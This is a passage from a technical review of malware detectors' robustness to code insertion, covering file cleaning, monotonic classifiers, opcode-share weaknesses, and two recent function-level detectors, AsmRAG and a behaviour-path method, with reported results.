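Cleaning eliminated the effect of data added at the end of files, but it also cut the EMBER detector's recall on unaltered malware by more than half. The AUC fell only from 91.2% to 87.8%, which understates the loss at a usable false positive rate. Stripping caused most of the loss, reducing recall to 33.2% on its own. All the benign files came from Windows installations, so some of the lost recall may have depended on traces of Microsoft's build process.

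Resetting the bytes between sections should make files altered there identical to the originals, but EMBER's recall on them after full cleaning was 5.7% instead of the expected 24.5%. The other detectors' results do match, so this discrepancy is probably an error or a fault in the cleaning.

Cleaning cannot remove added sections, because they are a proper part of the program and simple static analysis cannot distinguish them from the original sections. The third detector can handle them because adding a section does not change the features of the existing ones.

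Abusnaina and colleagues also submitted files to five commercial products. Cleaning improved detection for four of them, in one case from 82% to 93%. But the paper gives no false positive rates for cleaned benign files, so the improvement may come from the products treating any cleaned file as suspicious.

This kind of cleaning does little for a detector based on opcode counts. A disassembler that reads only the code sections already ignores data at the end of the file and between sections, and instructions inserted into a function survive all three steps. To remove them, a cleaning tool would have to establish that they have no effect. Compilers can do this in simple cases, but no method can decide for every program whether a given piece of code will ever run. Abusnaina and colleagues advise against opcode histograms because changing one entry can change others. They also acknowledge that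 packing remains a problem for their detector.

### Scores that cannot fall

A monotonic classifier is one whose score never falls when a feature rises. If x and x′ are the feature values of two programs and f is the score, the condition is

if xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ for every feature i, then f(x) ≤ f(x′)

A linear model satisfies this if none of its weights is negative. Developers can impose similar constraints on decision trees and neural networks.

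The condition concerns features, so it protects a program only if additions to the program never lower a feature. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, prove that the two requirements together are enough. If P′ is the program P with something added, and φ(P) stands for the features of P, then

φ(P) ≤ φ(P′), and therefore f(φ(P)) ≤ f(φ(P′))

If a monotonic detector flags a program P, it must also flag P′, the same program with any number of instructions added. Conversely, Gimenez and colleagues also prove that any detector that resists a given set of changes is equivalent to a monotonic classifier on some transformed version of its features.

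Features that record only whether an instruction is present meet the requirement, since adding one instruction cannot remove another. Raw counts of single opcodes also meet it. A monotonic detector on raw counts could not give any opcode a negative weight, such as the one C has in the first section's invented example.

A monotonic detector needs features that inserted instructions cannot lower. Raw counts of opcode n-grams do not qualify, because an instruction inserted between two others breaks up the pair they formed. Counts in a fixed-length window, like those in Khasawneh and colleagues' hardware detector, do not qualify either, because inserted instructions push others out of the window. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies monotonicity to a growing log of a program's activity, so that each new line can only raise the estimated probability of malware.

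A monotonic model's guarantee covers only additions, so an attacker would have to remove malicious features to evade it, as Microsoft explains. But in Abusnaina and colleagues' experiment, adding sections to files halved the monotonic detector's recall because the process also overwrote existing bytes. Cleaning the files first prevented most of that loss.

### Why the guarantee fails for shares

Opcode shares do not meet the requirement, because inserting instructions of one opcode lowers the shares of the others. Suppose a detector has no negative weights and flags a program when twice the share of opcode A exceeds 0.8. A program with 50 A instructions out of 100 scores 1.00, so the detector flags it. Adding 50 B instructions lowers the score to about 0.67, so the program escapes detection.

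Every detector that takes a complete histogram of opcode shares as input satisfies the monotonic condition, including detectors that are easy to evade. This is because shares sum to one, so no histogram can have every share at least as large as another's unless the two are identical.

Unlimited insertions can give a program any opcode frequencies, as long as all its original opcodes still appear. A detector that resists every such change has to ignore frequencies and use only which opcodes are present. This gives it little information, because nearly every program contains the common opcodes. Limits on a program's size or running time would let a detector use more of the opcode histogram.

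Gimenez and colleagues point out that histograms are typically not monotonic, and their experiments show how this affects detectors. They trained the detectors on 12,000 malicious and 12,000 benign Windows files, then tested them on malware from 550 families that were not in the training set. They measured robustness by running eight automated attacks on 200 malicious files that each detector had recognised, then calculating the share of files for which every attack failed.

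| Model | Features | AUC | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | EMBER | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotonic neural network | EMBER | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| Ordinary boosted trees | 40 chosen by hand | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| Monotonic boosted trees | 40 chosen by hand | 76.2% | 100% |

With the EMBER features, which include histograms, the monotonic network was less accurate than the ordinary one and easier to evade. The other set consisted of 40 features that are hard for an attacker to reduce, such as the number of sections. Ordinary boosted trees trained on these features already resisted nearly every attack, so the choice of features provided almost all the protection. Making the trees monotonic raised robustness by one point and lowered AUC by 16 points.

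Gimenez and colleagues also tried to repair the EMBER features by learning combinations whose values known attacks do not lower. A monotonic network using these combinations had an AUC of 93.0% and a robustness of 96.0%. The method needs examples of attacks, so its protection depends on the quality of those examples.

### What monotonic classifiers cost

In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) trained and tested a monotonic classifier on over a million Windows programs. It detected 62% of later malware at a false positive rate of 1%. They put the loss at about 13% compared with an ordinary classifier that could use any feature, so the figure includes the effects of both the constraint and giving up unsuitable features.

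*On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) attributes the loss to the condition being too strict, since it applies to benign files as well as malicious ones. It proposes requiring only that malicious files still be classified as malicious after an insertion. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021) proposes another compromise, limiting how far features that are easy to change can lower the score. By changing those features, an attacker could then reverse a borderline verdict but not a confident one.

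*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) reports the most recent measurements, based on 224,965 Android apps from Google Play, about a tenth of them malicious. The detectors were trained on apps from 2021, tested on apps from July 2022 to December 2024, and updated each month with 400 newly labelled apps. Their features record the presence of things such as permissions and system function calls, not opcodes.

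| Type of model | F1, ordinary | F1, monotonic | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 30.5% | 23.6% | 22.8% |
| Boosted trees | 38.1% | 23.9% | 37.2% |
| Neural network | 37.5% | 13.1% | 64.9% |
| MalSets | 48.1% | 38.4% | 20.2% |

Herzog and colleagues' own detector, MalSets, converts the text of each feature into a list of numbers and keeps the largest value at each position across all the app's features. Adding a feature can raise these values but never lower them, so only the final step, a weighted sum, needs non-negative weights. The conversion also lets MalSets use features that first appeared after training, which a detector with a fixed list of features would ignore.

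Herzog and colleagues tested five methods of inserting up to 100 pieces of code from benign apps into malware. None of the methods got any detected malware past a monotonic detector. The strongest method, which used full knowledge of the detector, succeeded at least 95% of the time against every ordinary detector except one.

The sequence network that Soi and colleagues evaded also keeps maximum values, but it lacks this protection, partly because its later layers can treat a strong response as a sign of a benign app.

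Monotonic classifiers lose accuracy because no feature can lower a program's malware score. A benign app that has every feature of a malicious one must therefore score at least as high. Herzog and colleagues apparently found that this affected 32% of the malware when the detector was limited to a list of 10,000 features, but only 3% when it could use every feature.

Raw opcode counts would make this problem worse, because a long program has more of nearly every opcode. Bilar's ordinary programs were much longer than his malware. A monotonic detector sensitive enough to flag the short malicious programs would probably flag many of the long harmless ones too. Dividing the counts by program length would solve that problem but turn them into shares and remove the guarantee.

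### Comparing functions with known malware

A detector that compares what code does should give the same verdict on two programs that do the same thing with different opcodes. AsmRAG, which Karbab presented in April 2026, attempts this one function at a time. It disassembles a program and uses a language model to turn each function into a vector, a long list of numbers that should be similar for functions that do similar things. It discards functions that closely resemble standard library code, then looks up the nearest neighbours of the rest in a collection of known malicious and benign functions. Each function gets the score

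function score = total similarity of malicious neighbours / total similarity of all neighbours

AsmRAG flags a function whose score exceeds 0.70. It flags the file if more than 15% of the remaining functions are flagged.

Karbab used 16,694 malicious files from 17 families and 24,120 benign files, and excluded packed programs. The known functions came from files first seen before June 2022, and the test files first appeared in June 2023 or later. AsmRAG had an F1 score of 96.0%, compared with 93.0% for a detector using EMBER features and 92.0% for a network that treats files as images. Karbab retrained both comparison detectors on the same data.

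The main robustness test used recompilation instead of inserted instructions. Karbab compiled the source code of five malware families with two compilers and five optimisation settings. Each test held out the files built with one setting. The table gives F1 scores for three of the held-out settings.

| Optimisation | EMBER | Image-based network | AsmRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2% | 92.0% | 96.8% |
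| Second level | 82.1% | 83.0% | 95.1% |
| Third level | 76.4% | 79.2% | 94.0% |

AsmRAG was clearly less sensitive to build settings than the other two. But its collection contained the same malware built with the other settings, so the test measured recognition of known programs in a new form. The test was also small, with about 30 malicious files per setting, and the description of the test sets includes no benign files. If there were none, the F1 score does not measure false alarms.

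The evidence on inserted instructions is a single example. AsmRAG detected a Ramnit sample that contained dead code and swapped registers, while the EMBER detector classified it as benign. The language model may have learned to disregard such changes, but a function's vector is not guaranteed to stay close to the original after an insertion.

The final verdict still depends on the share of functions flagged. A file with 20 flagged functions out of 100 scores 0.20 and exceeds the threshold, but with 50 more unflagged functions it would score 0.13 and pass as benign. Karbab argues that this score resists dilution and that AsmRAG can detect malware in files that are 90% benign code. But a file in which 90% of functions are benign would score about 0.10 unless the library filter first removed many of them. In the collection of known functions, the filter removed only 22%.

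AsmRAG also depends on successful disassembly. Karbab says the system handles ordinary packing with a generic unpacking step but fails when a protection tool translates the program into instructions for a custom virtual machine. It may miss malware that shares no logic with known families. Because it is slow, Karbab recommends it for files that a faster detector has already flagged.

### Tracing code back from system calls

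*Behavior-Centric Malware Classification with Fine-Grained Malicious Logic Localization* (Baral, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that selects code by tracing the program's possible paths backwards from calls to sensitive system functions, such as those that write files or send data. Each path is a chain of basic blocks, which are short runs of instructions without a branch in the middle. One neural network processes the chains as sequences, another processes them as graphs, and the method takes a weighted average of their results.

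Code outside these paths does not affect the result, so the method should ignore many insertions. An instruction inserted into a block on one of the paths still changes the input, because the method replaces registers, addresses and constants with general symbols but keeps the opcodes.

Baral and colleagues report 99.87% accuracy in sorting malware into 43 families. The best of three earlier methods, which they reimplemented because the original code was unavailable, reached 93.91%. They did not test altered files, so their claim that the method resists such changes rests only on its design. They also used no benign files, so the result doesn't show that the method can detect malware.

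Manual work may also have contributed to the accuracy. Baral and colleagues inspected around 50 samples from each family and wrote rules that give each block a threat score, which both networks use. They drew these samples from across the dataset, so the rules may be based partly on test files.

To check what the networks relied on, Baral and colleagues compared the most influential behaviours in ten samples with those they had labelled malicious by hand. Between 80% and 100% of the labelled behaviours were among the most influential. In a sample of the Mydoom worm, the top ten were all file or network operations, such as writing to a file and sending data. These fit what Mydoom does, but harmless programs do them too, and the researchers acknowledge that a sensitive call alone does not show malicious intent.

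The method needs a disassembler that can recover the program's possible paths. Some calls remain unidentified, and their proportion varies with the malware family and the kind of packing. If a packed file hides the original code, the method can't follow paths through that code.

### Resistance to insertion and biased training data

A defence against insertion makes a detector harder to evade by changing a program, but it does not correct what the detector learned from its training files. Suppose a monotonic detector has learned that traces of a certain packer indicate malware, because only the malicious training files used that packer. Inserting instructions cannot lower a program's score, but the detector will wrongly flag harmless programs that use the same packer, and nothing else in those programs can lower their scores.

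Monotonic classifiers rule out some shortcuts because they cannot treat Microsoft's name, a certificate or a compiler's typical run of push instructions as evidence that a program is benign. Some of the accuracy they lose in ordinary tests may therefore have come from cues that would fail on files from other sources. Testing the ordinary and monotonic versions on benign files from a new source would show how much, but Herzog and colleagues used a single dataset, and Gimenez and colleagues varied the malware families in their test rather than the source of the benign files.

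AsmRAG may also retain traces of how a program was compiled. Karbab keeps register names in the input because they help capture the compiler's conventions and optimisation choices. The recompilation results suggest that these traces do not dominate AsmRAG's verdicts, but a function could still resemble its nearest neighbours partly because the same compiler produced them all.

Better data does not prevent evasion either. Herzog and colleagues took all their apps from Google Play, so their detectors could not separate the classes by app store, yet the strongest attack still evaded almost all the ordinary detectors. By contrast, added sections barely affected Abusnaina and colleagues' section-based detector, but all the benign files in its training data came from Microsoft.
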